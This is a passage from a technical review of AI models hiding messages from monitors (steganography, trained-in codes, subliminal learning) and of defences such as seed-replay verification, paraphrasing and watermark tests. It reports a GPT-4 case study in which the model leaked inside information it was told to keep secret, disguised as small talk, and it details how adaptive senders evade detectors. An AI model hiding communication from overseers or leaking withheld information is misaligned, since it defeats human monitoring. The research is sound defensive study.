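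The shift was small for any single text. A t-statistic of 5.11 over 300 pairs means the average difference was about 0.3 standard deviations. If the differences follow a normal distribution, a test with a 1% false-positive rate would catch only about 2% of texts when applied to one pair at a time. The p-value is low because the test pooled 300 pairs. A monitor also usually doesn't have the original text to compare with.

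Shportko's bound is compatible with the existence of perfect schemes because it compares the rewritten text with the original, not with other rewrites. An innocent rewrite also involves random choices between words, which can make it more complex than the original too. A perfect scheme replaces these choices with an encrypted payload that looks just as random. Its text is therefore more complex than the original but no more complex than other rewrites, which a monitor would need to use for comparison.

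### What GPT-4 could hide by itself

All these schemes rely on software that controls how the model picks its words. Motwani and colleagues tested how well six models released between 2019 and 2023 could hide messages without it. In each run, one model had to pass a secret word to a second model in a short paragraph, while a third model of equal ability tried to find the word. The sender and receiver both had a paragraph from a Wikipedia article written in December 2023, too recent to be in the models' training data. The third model didn't have this paragraph.

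A run counted as a success if the receiver found the word and the overseer didn't.

| Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 | 18% |
| GPT-4 | 26% |

More capable models generally did better, although the larger Llama model did slightly worse than the smaller one. The payload was tiny, about 13 bits if the secret word came from a list of 10,000 equally likely words.

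In some of the other 74% of runs, the receiver may have failed to find the word, so the figure can't be read as the rate at which the overseer caught GPT-4. It depends on the skill of the sender, the receiver and the overseer. The experiment also did not measure false alarms. In the published example, the overseer was told that the message hid a word and was asked what it was. An overseer reading real logs would first have to decide whether they contained a hidden message.

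In another respect the overseer was at a disadvantage, because it lacked the shared paragraph, which worked like a key. An operator that can read its agents' prompts and files would have that paragraph. Motwani and colleagues also ran an older OpenAI evaluation in which the overseer and the receiver had the same information, and fewer than 10% of messages got through undetected. They consider that evaluation flawed in the opposite direction. The receiver knew that there was a message to decode, while the overseer had to work this out first, though a cautious overseer could assume it.

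Nobody ran a token-level test on these messages, but they probably contained a signal it could detect. In the published example, the secret word is "jellyfish", and a paragraph about a musician repeatedly refers to the sea. A clean copy of the model, asked to write about the same musician, would presumably give those phrases a low probability. The overseer in that example read the paragraph and guessed that the secret word was the musician's name.

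In a separate case study, GPT-4 acted as an investment assistant that held inside information and had orders not to reveal it. It refused to give advice based on that information until it and the user both had some background knowledge that the overseer seemed to lack. It then passed on the information in a message that could look like small talk about a harmless subject such as the weather. Such a message provides little evidence for a token-level test, because the signal can depend on a single choice of topic.

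### Agreeing on a code

The instructions in the hidden-word test helped the models by stating that a message was coming and that the shared paragraph was the way to hide it. Motwani and colleagues also measured how often two copies of GPT-4 chose the same scheme when they couldn't discuss it. At a temperature of 1, the copies named the same simple scheme 56% of the time and the same multi-step scheme 16% of the time. When each copy had to write its half of the code, the halves matched 22% of the time.

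Lowering the temperature to zero raised the last figure to 40% but lowered the first to the same level. The copies could still disagree because one was prompted as a sender and the other as a receiver. Two instances with different jobs in the same system would have the same difficulty.

GPT-4 also couldn't carry out modern encryption in any trial without tools, but it could when it was able to run code. A code that a model improvises without encryption is more likely to leave traces that a token-level test can detect. Rippin, Marshall and colleagues found in *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) that the main obstacle for agents with tools is now agreeing on a scheme.

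Motwani and colleagues concluded in 2024 that monitoring and standard security measures could probably contain the risk from models at the time, but warned that the relevant abilities were improving quickly. The models they tested are now several generations old.

### What newer models can do without writing

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in December 2026 that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

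Without writing down its steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The limit for the models that AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

This result bears on covert signalling, although it is not a test of hidden messages. A model that solves a problem without writing its working has sent nothing to anyone, so a token-level test of its answer has no payload to find. GPT-4 usually had to write out its reasoning to do anything complicated, and a monitor that read the reasoning could see the model planning a code. A model that can do more without writing might also be able to plan and apply a code without writing it down. The monitor could then test only the finished message, which is usually much shorter than the reasoning.

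### Codes trained into a model

A code can also come from training. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) notes that the older programmed schemes need close control over how a model generates text and don't persist from one deployment to the next. Behaviour trained into the weights does persist, and every instance that runs on those weights inherits it, so the instances don't need to agree on a code.

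*Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) describes a test of five open models from the Qwen, Llama, Ministral and Phi families, each with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model to carry a 32-bit secret in its ordinary answers, then tested it on prompts and secrets that had not appeared in training. They counted a message as an exact match only if it yielded all 32 bits. A 32-bit secret has more than four billion possible values, far more than the single word in the GPT-4 experiment could have.

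The training did little damage to the models' other abilities. On six standard benchmarks, the average change ranged from −0.8% to −6.4%, and most individual scores stayed within 2% of the original. An operator who checked only that a model still performed well could easily miss that it had been trained this way.

The researchers detected the altered models using probes, which measure how strongly a model's internal activity points in a particular direction. In all five cases, the reading was much stronger for the altered model than for the original, especially at the last layer they tracked. Probing requires access to the weights and provides a different kind of evidence from a statistical test on the model's text.

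If an operator runs such a model many times and changes only the secret, a two-sample test might also detect a large difference in the text. Suppose a receiver with a fixed decoding program, and no other key, recovers the right secret from at least 90% of messages. The program will then read at least 90% of the messages sent with secret A as A, and at most 10% of those sent with secret B as A, so the total variation distance between the two sets must be at least 0.8. Finding that difference without the decoding program could still take many runs. But some comparison can always detect a reliable code of this kind, which isn't true of a code with a fresh secret key.

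*Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* calls statistical detection indirect evidence, which can also fail when a sender adapts, and recovery of the payload direct evidence that information has passed. A classifier that flags a message may be reacting to a watermark, a new prompt or an unfamiliar subject. Those explanations no longer work if a monitor can repeatedly extract the sender's secret.

### Traits that pass through training data

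Models can also influence each other through data that contains no message in the usual sense. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls, then had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences so that only numbers remained and trained a second model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training.

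The effect appeared when both models came from the same base model, and generally disappeared when they came from different ones. Cloud and colleagues also give a mathematical reason. If two models start from the same weights, a small enough training step that makes the second imitate the first on any data, even numbers unrelated to owls, will move the second towards the first in general, or at least not away from it.

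The second model picked up the preference only after training had adjusted its weights on thousands of examples. When Cloud and colleagues put the number sequences in a model's prompt instead of its training data, the model did not pick up the preference. Two AI instances that exchange messages at run time keep the weights they started with, and the receiver only reads what the sender wrote. The result therefore doesn't show that instances have a ready-made secret language, even though they share the same weights.

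This effect also doesn't require a sender to choose what to transmit. The first model wrote numbers because a prompt asked for them, and its preference affected them as a side effect. The numbers pass on a general tendency, while a covert message at run time would have to convey a particular fact.

Given enough sequences, a token-level two-sample test against a clean copy of the base model could in principle detect that these numbers came from an altered model. The two models' output distributions must differ, because if the owl-loving model produced every sequence with the same probability as the ordinary model, training on its numbers would have the same effect on average. The test would not show what the alteration was. Cloud and colleagues had language models examine the data for signs of the trait, but the models could not reliably find any.

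If an operator trains its next model on logs that its current agents wrote, it risks passing on a trait without any instance signalling to another. To detect this, a monitor would have to compare the whole training set with the output of a clean model and decide which differences mattered, rather than test individual messages for a payload.

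## What changes when the operator controls the sampling randomness?

The monitors in these experiments saw only the finished text and had to guess how the sender chose its words. An operator that runs the model itself can set and log the sampling seed, then use it with the weights and the prompt to work out which token each draw should have produced.

A watermark detector flags a text when its words agree with a key more often than chance allows, whereas a verifier with the sampling seed expects nearly every word to agree and flags a text when too many don't. Both tests can use the same arithmetic. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, note that most modern serving software draws tokens by the rule behind the Gumbel-max watermark, except that the random numbers come from a seed rather than from a key combined with the preceding words. Rinberg and colleagues compare their method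 to an extremely brittle watermark that every honest output carries and any tampering breaks.

### The theft this check is meant to stop

Rinberg and colleagues designed their method to prevent the theft of a model's weights. They assume an attacker fully controls the server running the model and wants to send the weights to an outside partner. An operator can restrict most routes out of a data centre, but the server has to send text to users, and a large service may send about a terabyte a day. The attacker therefore hides pieces of the weights in ordinary answers. The partner can submit any prompts and may have an exact copy of the model's token probabilities.

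The defence relies on parts of the system that the attacker doesn't control. A logging system records every prompt, answer and seed, and no answer can leave without a matching prompt. An isolated verification server then checks a random sample of the logged answers, which the attacker can't predict. The scheme does not cover timing or other side channels.

The seeds must also come from a trusted source. An attacker that could choose them might try a thousand or so until one produced an answer that encoded the next 10 bits of the weights. That answer would pass the check because the model really does produce it from that seed.

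### Replaying a logged answer

The verifier feeds the prompt and the logged answer through the model in a single pass to get the token probabilities at every position, given the text that actually came before. It then repeats each draw with the logged seed and compares the result with the logged token. It doesn't generate a new answer for comparison because once the two answers differed at one word, such as "the cat sat beside" instead of "the cat sat on", everything after that word could differ for innocent reasons.

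Even an honest server won't match perfectly, because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again, but adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The order in which a server adds numbers depends on its chips, its software and how many other requests it is handling. Token scores therefore vary slightly between runs, and if two tokens are almost tied, the server can choose a different one.

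Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the same prompt 1,000 times with the same seed and combined the answers into a tree that branched wherever they diverged. About 95% of the points in the tree had only one continuation, and nearly all the others had two. When the researchers ran Llama 3.1 8B on their own server, 99.8% of the points had only one.

Karvonen and colleagues measured how often the verifier's token matched the server's over several hundred thousand tokens per setup. The honest setups differed in their chips, software or how they split the work between chips.

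| Model | Honest setups | Weights stored at 4 bits | Wrong seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 92% | 76% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99% | 92% | 79% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 95–100% | 93% | 85% |

The last column gives the match rate when a server ignores the agreed seed. At least three quarters of the tokens still match, because many tokens are nearly certain whatever the random number. The 95% figure for Qwen3-30B-A3B came from a server that used different software from the verifier's. When the server and verifier used the same chips and software, nearly every token matched.

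### How suspicious is a mismatch?

Counting mismatches treats a near tie the same as a blatant substitution. Rinberg and colleagues therefore estimate the fixed-seed sampling likelihood, the probability that an honest server with this seed and ordinary numerical noise would have produced the logged token.

Some software uses inverse transform sampling, the method in the weather example, where a u below 0.5 gives "sunny" and one between 0.5 and 0.8 gives "cold". To allow for noise, the verifier replaces u with a bell curve centred on u and measures how much of the curve lies inside the logged token's interval. If the curve has a standard deviation of 0.01 and u is 0.62, the "sunny" interval is 12 standard deviations away, so the likelihood of "sunny" is practically zero. If u is 0.505, "cold" has a likelihood of 69% and "sunny" 31%, so the verifier could accept either word.

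With Gumbel-max sampling, the software adds a random number gᵢ, multiplied by the temperature T, to each token's score zᵢ and outputs the token with the highest total. The verifier recalculates the totals and measures how far the logged token t falls short of the winner:

gap = maxᵢ(zᵢ + T·gᵢ) − (z_t + T·g_t)

A matching token has a gap of zero. With the random numbers from the earlier watermark example, "cold" scores 0.66 higher than "mild" and 0.90 higher than "sunny". When Karvonen and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B honestly, only about one token in 1,000 had a gap above 0.15, so replacing "cold" with either word would stand out. Their score, Token-DiFR, is the average gap over many tokens, after capping extreme values. Rinberg and colleagues convert the gap into a likelihood by estimating how often noise in the scores would close it.

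### How much can still leak?

The likelihood limits leakage however the attacker hides the message. At each position, the verifier accepts only tokens whose likelihood exceeds a cut-off. If it accepts k tokens, an attacker must choose one of them to pass, which sends at most log₂ k bits. Usually k is 1, so the attacker can send nothing at that position.

However, the likelihood estimate gave about 0.1% of honest tokens on Qwen3-30B-A3B the most suspicious score possible. Rinberg and colleagues reduced this problem by also checking how highly the model ranked the token before any randomness was applied. In their main results, they call a token that fails the likelihood test "suspicious" if it is among the model's top 8 and "dangerous" if it isn't. A choice among 8 tokens can carry 3 bits of hidden information, while a free choice from the whole vocabulary can carry about 17.

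The method was tested on four open Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chats and answers of up to 500 tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it limited the leak to less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum, with a false-positive rate below 0.01%. This would slow a theft more than 200-fold, from two days to more than a year. Results were slightly worse with prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens.

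The false-positive rate applies to single tokens. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, about 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one token labelled dangerous, so an operator that investigated every such answer would mostly investigate honest ones.

The 200-fold figure is also relative to having no check at all, where an attacker could send gibberish. A careful attacker would already be limited by the entropy of natural text. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B with the same sampling settings on other prompts, the average surprise was 0.27 nats (0.39 bits) per token, which is roughly the most that a perfect hiding scheme could carry. If the theoretical maximum is 17 bits per token, a 200-fold reduction leaves about 0.09 bits. The guaranteed reduction is therefore only about fourfold against an attacker that can already evade every text-only test.

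This matters more for signalling between instances than for stolen weights, because an instance may need to send only a few bits, while a thief has to send a huge file. At 0.09 bits per token, a 13-bit secret word would fit into about 150 tokens. Rinberg and colleagues studied only the theft of weights, so extending their result to short messages is an inference, but it suggests that a limit strict enough to protect the weights may still let a secret word through.

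Real leaks should be smaller than this limit, which assumes that the receiver knows the seed and the model's exact probabilities. Rinberg and colleagues also prove a tighter limit for receivers that don't know the seed. If 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one, the limit is just over 0.02 bits per token, so the secret word would need about 650 tokens. The proof also requires that each random draw depend on the tokens before it and that the attacker have little time to search for convenient answers. Rinberg and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could find prompts that produce more near ties than ordinary chats do.

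### Catching a rigged sampler

An attacker that exceeds the limit has to send tokens that don't match the seed. Suppose a rigged server hides 20 bits in a 200-token answer, using 20 even choices between two words. The seed already gives the right word for about half the bits, and the server has to override it for the other 10. If 1% of honest tokens mismatch, the verifier would find about 12 mismatches, compared with about 2 in an honest answer. Only about one honest answer in a million would have 12 or more. If the payload looks random, a text-only test would find nothing.

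Smaller payloads are harder to catch in a single answer. A server that hides 4 bits adds only about 2 mismatches. If the verifier flags answers with 8 or more mismatches, it flags 0.1% of honest answers and about 3% of answers with 4 hidden bits. After 20 such answers, the verifier would have counted about 80 mismatches instead of the 40 expected from an honest server, a difference of more than six standard deviations. These figures assume that honest mismatches are independent, but a change of chips or a busy period could produce many at once.

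Karvonen and colleagues simulated a fault that resembles sparse signalling. For 1% of tokens, the sampler ignored the model's probabilities and picked at random from the top 2 or the top 32 candidates. On Llama 3.1 8B, both versions were detectable from the average gap with modest amounts of text. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the top-2 version was not detectable this way when the verifier had to tolerate differences between several types of honest server. Counting only the very largest gaps separated faulty from honest servers perfectly with 10,000 tokens. A sender that overrode one token in a hundred might leave a similar trace, although the experiment did not include hidden messages.

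Larger changes were much easier to find. Karvonen and colleagues report the AUC, the probability that a batch of tokens from an altered server scores higher than an honest batch. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the AUC for a wrong seed was 0.9999 after 100 tokens, and the AUC for weights stored at 4 bits was 0.9993 after 300 tokens. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was hard to detect, with an AUC of 0.77 after 10,000 tokens.

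They also showed that knowing the seed helps catch a dishonest provider who serves a cheaper 4-bit model and lowers its temperature until the average surprise of its text matches the original's. A test based on average surprise did little better than guessing, but Token-DiFR, which uses the seed, still detected the change. Many texts have the same average surprise, but only a few match the tokens the original model would produce with that seed at nearly every position.

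### When the model itself is signalling

A verifier with the seed can show that the software drew the tokens correctly from the model's probabilities, but not that those probabilities are free of covert signalling. If a private rule in an instance's prompt raises the probability of "cold" from 0.30 to 0.76, the replay also gives 0.76, so the verifier finds no mismatch. A code learned in training would also pass this check.

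For this reason, Rinberg and colleagues exclude leaks that the model itself intends. But signalling between instances is more likely to be of this kind, because an instance can't normally alter the sampler. It would have to break into the serving software first, and the check would be useful if it did.

An instance could also use ordinary tools to get around the check. For example, it could run code that encrypts a message and turns the result into an innocent-looking paragraph, then copy that paragraph into its answer. Copying is predictable, so the replay would match almost perfectly. But the replay works only if the tool's output is in the logged context, and a monitor could find it there. If the replay succeeds, the monitor can conclude that any hidden message came from the weights or from something in the log.

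Another gap arises when software drafts several answers and lets the agent choose one. Each draft is correctly sampled from its own seed, so they all pass the check. If an agent can choose freely among eight drafts, its choice can carry 3 bits. To control this, the operator would have to log the discarded drafts too, or take the choice away from the agent.

*Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) proves a general version of this point. A sender that can choose freely among M permitted messages can convey log₂ M bits through its choice. An agent that picks one of eight equally acceptable plans at each step could send 30 bits in ten steps. Tailor proposes a protocol in which a message counts only if a small program can verify its format, its place in the conversation and a proof that ties it to permitted inputs and public random numbers. The public random numbers prevent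 a sender from redrafting until it gets a convenient message, but they don't stop it from choosing what to say.

A fixed rule for choosing between acceptable plans would remove that freedom, but somebody would have to define the acceptable plans in a form a program can check. That seems feasible for a status update and much harder for a negotiation. In Tailor's experiments, a trained decoder could recover almost nothing under the strictest version of the protocol, but that version was slow, with a median of 27.5 seconds per turn. In less restricted tests, leakage was concentrated in planning and tool use.

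### Comparing two secrets with one seed

Controlling the seed could still help against a signalling model, although neither Rinberg nor Karvonen and colleagues tested this. When an operator reverses a suspected secret in an agent's notes and compares the outputs, much of the difference between them is due to chance. Using the same seed for both outputs removes most of that variation.

Suppose the fact raises the probability of "begin" over "start" from 50% to 55%. With separate draws, the operator would need about 1,900 messages of each kind for a 50% chance of detecting the difference at p = 0.001. With shared draws and inverse transform sampling, the word changes only when the shared draw u is between 0.50 and 0.55, which happens 5% of the time. If numerical noise changes the word 1% of the time, a little over 100 pairs of messages would be enough.

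The 1% figure is optimistic because changing any line in a prompt can slightly shift the probabilities of unrelated words, even in an honest agent. The operator would need to measure this effect by changing irrelevant facts too. It would also have to replay the original text position by position, as the verifier does, because one changed word would otherwise alter everything after it.

### Cost, and who can run the check

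Verification takes little compute when the attacker needs many messages. If 1% of answers are malicious, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that one verification chip for about every 200,000 chips serving users would be enough to catch a theft of model weights.

If an instance sends its secret only once, a verifier that checks one message in 10,000 would almost certainly miss it, so the operator would need to check every message between agents. Running a text through the model is typically three to five times as fast as generating it, so checking every message would add roughly a fifth to a third of the computing used to write them.

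Operators can also remove the numerical noise with special software that makes every run on the same type of hardware identical. This would leave a rigged sampler no way to vary its output. According to Rinberg and colleagues, it currently takes about 60% more computing, and the verifier would still need the logs and seeds.

The verifier also has to reproduce the sampling software's behavior exactly. In some programs, such as Ollama, the sampler skips a random draw when only one token remains after filtering. A verifier that didn't skip it too would use the wrong random draws for later tokens. If the provider watermarks its text, the verifier also needs the watermark key. Many services speed up generation by having a small model propose tokens that a large model accepts or rejects. For these, the verifier would need a record of which tokens the large model accepted. Karvonen and colleagues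 describe a way to do this but have not tested it.

These requirements are manageable within one company, but they rule out most checks between companies. If a buyer's agent negotiates with a seller's agent, neither company will normally share its weights, private prompt and seeds with the other. Each could verify its own agent and report that it passed, but the other would have to trust the report.

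With open weights, an outsider can at least test a service at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most likely token, so the seed doesn't matter. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on five services that offered Llama 3.1 8B. Two had scores consistent with the versions they advertised, and three differed more from the reference. Two of those three used an older prompt format, which probably explained much of the difference. A dishonest service could still behave properly at temperature zero and cheat at every other setting.

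## What happens when the signallers adapt to the detector?

An operator can't detect a code in a prompt or in the weights by replaying its agents' sampling, and it usually can't replay another company's agents. In both cases the monitor has to test the text, and a sender whose messages stop getting through may change its method. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) followed hidden messages through a whole defence, from the detector to the receiver, and then let the sender react.

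### Three hiding methods and one detector

They started with 160 ordinary answers from two open models, about 64 or 256 tokens long, on five conversational and five technical topics. They then tried to hide a message in each answer in three ways:

- **Token rank.** At each position, a key splits the model's eight most likely tokens into two groups, and the sender picks from one group for a 0 and the other for a 1.
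- **Synonyms.** The sender swaps a few words according to a shared codebook.
- **Invisible characters.** The sender inserts characters that take up no space on the screen.

All three methods worked on 104 of the answers. Together with the clean originals, this gave 416 texts.

The detector combines 17 measurements in a logistic regression, a formula that weights each measurement and turns the total into a probability. Two small language models each supply five measurements of how predictable the text is, such as its average surprise and its share of very unlikely tokens. Five more compare the two models' results. The last two measure whether the answer addresses the prompt and how close its meaning is to that of its paraphrase. A separate scanner flags invisible characters. In this first part of the study, Dimgba and Williams tested the detector only on topics it had not seen in training.

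The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the number of messages flagged at a strict setting. That setting also flagged 1 of the 104 clean texts.

| Hiding method | Payload | AUC | Messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token rank | 1 bit per token | 0.99 | 51 of 104 |
| Synonyms | 1 to 4 bits per text | 0.73 | 1 of 104 |
| Invisible characters | 8 bits per text | 1.00 | 104 of 104 |

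The detector missed nearly every synonym message, even though it caught half of the messages when averaged over the three methods. The token-rank method leaves a strong trace because it ignores how likely each token is. If the model gives one token a 99% probability and that token is in the wrong group, the sender has to choose a token with a probability below 1%. A synonym message changes only a few words, so measurements averaged over the whole text barely change. Training a separate classifier on synonym messages alone raised the AUC only to 0.74.

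None of these methods preserves the model's probabilities, as a perfect scheme would.

### A good rewriter behind a poor detector

In this defence, one of the two small models that supply the detector's measurements also rewrites suspicious texts, keeping the meaning but changing the wording and sentence structure. Dimgba and Williams compared rewriting every text with rewriting only the flagged ones, at the strict setting and at a more sensitive one. They counted a message as stopped if the receiver could no longer recover all of it.

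| | Rewrite every text | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-rank messages stopped | 104 of 104 | 104 of 104 | 51 of 104 |
| Synonym messages stopped | 103 of 104 | 72 of 104 | 1 of 104 |
| Clean texts rewritten | 104 of 104 | 35 of 104 | 1 of 104 |

The share of messages stopped is roughly the share flagged multiplied by the share that rewriting destroys. For synonym messages at the strict setting, the detector flagged 1% and rewriting destroys 99%, so only about 1% were stopped. A better rewriter would make almost no difference, because the other 103 messages were not flagged and never reached the rewriter. The sensitive setting stopped most of the synonym messages, but it also altered a third of the innocent texts.

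An operator could drop the detector and rewrite every message instead, which doesn't require knowing the code. The receiver's decoder still produced 946 bits from the rewritten token-rank messages, but only 469 were correct, about as many as random guessing would give. But a code carried in the meaning would survive rewriting that preserves the meaning.

Rewriting can also damage innocent messages. In a later part of the study, the rewritten clean texts scored 0.96 on average for similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical, but the same model did the rewriting and measured the similarity. Even when the score is high, a price, an instruction or a line of code may have changed, and in messages between agents one altered digit could do more damage than a hidden message.

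Earlier evidence on paraphrasing is mixed. Dimgba and Williams cite 2023 work by Roger and Greenblatt in which paraphrasing substantially restricted what models could encode in their written reasoning. They also note that some watermarks remain detectable after paraphrasing if the text is long enough. A short hidden message may therefore be easier to destroy than a faint pattern spread through a long log.

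Making the rewriter less predictable didn't help. When it chose its wording at random, 10 of 312 rewrites left the synonym message intact, and 7 of the 104 messages survived at least one of their three rewrites. A sender that repeated its message would have a new chance of getting it through each time.

### Switching methods after a failure

Dimgba and Williams then reran the contest over four rounds, using 48 of the answers and the sensitive setting. Half of the senders started with token rank and half with synonyms. After each round, the sender learned whether the detector had flagged its message and whether the whole message had arrived, but it used only the delivery result to choose its next move.

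In the first round, 10 bits got through in total. Senders that repeated the same message in the same way still delivered 10 bits in the last round, and those that varied the details of one method delivered 12. Senders that switched methods after a failure delivered 19 bits from the second round on, or 20 when the rewriter chose its wording at random. Every complete message that got through used synonyms. Switching helped mainly because senders that had failed with token rank moved to synonyms, which the detector handled badly.

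This result is weak evidence. Switching helped in only six or seven of the 48 cases, and the difference was not statistically significant after a correction for the study's 27 comparisons. The senders also had few options, because they could only choose methods from a fixed list, and 28 of the 48 answers allowed only one version of the synonym code. However, most versions of the detector were trained on the same answers they were tested on, which probably made detection look better than it would on new text.

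Twenty bits across 48 answers is a tiny amount, but some secrets take only one bit.

### Finding a diluted signal

A message hidden in synonym choices is hard to detect because only a few words carry it. Watermarked text that people have edited poses a similar problem, since some tokens still match the key and the rest are noise. *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this harms a detector that has the key. At a 1% false-positive rate, existing tests detected 87.8% of unedited 400-token Gumbel-max texts. Detection fell to 64.7% when a random 5% of the tokens were replaced with synonyms, and to 30.2% when the 5% with the strongest watermark signal were replaced.

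Small edits do so much damage partly because the keyed numbers depend on the preceding tokens. If the key uses the last four tokens, changing one token spoils its score and the next four. Random changes to 5% of the tokens would then spoil about 23% of the scores.

Targeted edits are worse for the detector because a few tokens make up much of the sum. Even in 400 unmarked tokens, the 20 highest values typically account for about a fifth of Aaronson's total. Replacing them with average tokens lowers the total by about 60, or three standard deviations.

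Li and colleagues designed Tr-GoF, a goodness-of-fit test, for this situation. It converts each keyed number U into a p-value, 1 − U, and compares the share of p-values below every possible cut-off with the share expected in unmarked text. Suppose 35 of 400 tokens have p-values below 0.05. Chance would give 20, with a standard deviation of 4.4, so the excess is 3.4 standard deviations. The test takes the largest excess over all cut-offs, leaving out the few smallest p-values because they fluctuate too much. Simulated unmarked texts show how large that maximum can get by chance.

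Li and colleagues prove that this test reaches the theoretical limit for diluted signals. They suppose that in a text of n tokens, a share n^(−p) still carries the watermark, and that at each position the model has a probability of about n^(−q) of choosing something other than its top token. As n grows, the two kinds of test succeed under different conditions:

- Tr-GoF succeeds if q + 2p < 1.
- Tests that add up scores succeed only if q + p < 1/2.

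When p is above 1/2, fewer than about √n tokens carry a signal and every test fails, which matches the square-root law. If the text stays fairly unpredictable, so that q is 0, both kinds of test work up to that limit. Tr-GoF does better when the text is also very predictable, because the remaining evidence is concentrated in a few rare tokens with U close to 1, and a sum adds the noise from all the other tokens.

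These results apply in the limit of very long texts. At 250 tokens, He and colleagues found little difference between Tr-GoF and the best sum after ordinary edits. When they deleted 20% of the words from Gumbel-max text, Tr-GoF missed 0.4% of the texts and the best sum missed 0.5%. For SynthID, Tr-GoF missed 7.8% and the best sum missed 6.0%.

The choice of test mattered much more when the editor knew the key. He et al. simulated such an editor by replacing the highest-scoring half of the values in 300-token texts with random ones. The table shows the share of marked texts that each test missed.

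| Scheme | Best sum | Tr-GoF | Kuiper's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 38.0% | 34.7% | 14.6% |
| Inverse transform | 34.6% | 33.7% | 0.4% |
| SynthID | 94.5% | 83.8% | 0.1% |

Removing the highest values leaves too few high scores and too many just below them. The shortage and the excess largely cancel in a sum, but Kuiper's test adds the largest deviations in each direction, so it detects the distortion the editing caused. However, it missed 16.9% of SynthID texts after ordinary deletions, nearly three times as many as the best sum did. If the kind of dilution is unknown, a monitor could run both tests at a 0.5% false-positive rate each, which keeps the combined rate at or below 1%.

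### When the sender does the diluting

These findings apply only partly to a sender that deliberately spreads its signal thinly. Unlike an editor, who can destroy the whole signal, the sender has to leave enough for its partner to read. If the partner has the key but doesn't know which words carry the message, it faces the same noise as a monitor with the key.

Two signallers can also agree on the positions in advance, which gives the receiver an advantage that no one has in edited text. Suppose the tokens at 20 agreed positions in a 1,000-token message are all green. The receiver checks only those 20, and they would all be green by chance in about one in a million texts. A monitor with the key but not the positions counts about 510 green tokens instead of the expected 500, for a z-score of 0.6. With a green list, goodness-of-fit tests can't improve on this.

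Diluting the signal means the monitor needs much more text, even when the signallers use the same code in many messages. In the earlier example, where 64% of an instance's tokens were green, the right key gave a z-score of 3.1 after about 120 tokens. If the instance used the code for only a tenth of its tokens, the green share would fall to 51.4%, and the monitor would need about 12,000 tokens to reach the same z-score.

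Li and colleagues also assume that the tokens without a signal are pure noise. A sender could violate that assumption by choosing its other words to offset the signal. Results from He and colleagues suggest that such corrections can leave a distortion of their own, but the edits they studied were meant to erase a watermark rather than preserve a message.

The biggest obstacle is that all of these tests require the key. A monitor without the key can only borrow the idea of checking the whole distribution of scores as well as the average, which Zhu and colleagues' rank test already does.

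### Hidden bit rate against detectability

Ghanem describes adaptation as a contest between how much the sender transmits and how far it departs from innocent behaviour. A way of encoding messages, e, delivers r(e) bits per round. Ghanem measures this by mutual information, meaning how much the receiver's guess reveals about the intended payload. The same encoding has a relative entropy ε(e) from the cover distribution. The sender's problem is to

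maximise r(e) subject to ε(e) ≤ ε̄

where ε̄ is the largest departure it is willing to risk. The monitor, in turn, looks for a test that keeps its power high against every encoding the sender might adopt, at a fixed false-positive rate.

Because relative entropy limits a test's power, Ghanem infers a frontier, a bit rate r* below which no test does meaningfully better than guessing. The paper states this without a full proof, and the frontier can't be a fixed number. The square-root law implies that an imperfect sender signalling at any steady rate eventually becomes detectable, so r* must fall as the monitor's log grows. The law doesn't limit perfect schemes in this way.

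Tools give agents more places to hide a signal, such as the order of their search queries. Ghanem writes that this lowers r*, but by the paper's definition it should raise r*, because the sender can then transmit more without being noticeable. The conclusion that tools shrink the detectable region still holds. Tool interfaces that accept only fixed formats and strip out extra spaces would help the monitor.

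The frontier also depends on how much the monitor sees. If the messages are independent and the monitor sees a random quarter of them, the relative entropy available to it falls to a quarter, so the largest possible gap between power and false-positive rate, √(ε/2), halves.

To measure the frontier, Ghanem proposes having a simulated attacker repeatedly revise its code to evade a detector that combines wording, timing, tool calls and links between messages and outcomes. The attacker knows how the detector works but not which innocent episodes were used to set its threshold. It keeps a revision only if the detector's score falls and the message still gets through at some minimum rate. This would produce a curve of detection accuracy over successive rounds and a "half-life", the round by which accuracy has fallen halfway to chance. Testing a detector only against a fixed code gives a single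 score that may be out of date as soon as the sender changes anything. Ghanem has not yet run the experiment, and the result tables contain only labelled placeholders.

In this design, the attacker's changes reduce the detector's power but don't change its false-positive rate, because the threshold comes from episodes with no signallers. False alarms increase only if the operator responds by making the detector more sensitive, as in Dimgba and Williams's study.

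### Signals spread over many sessions

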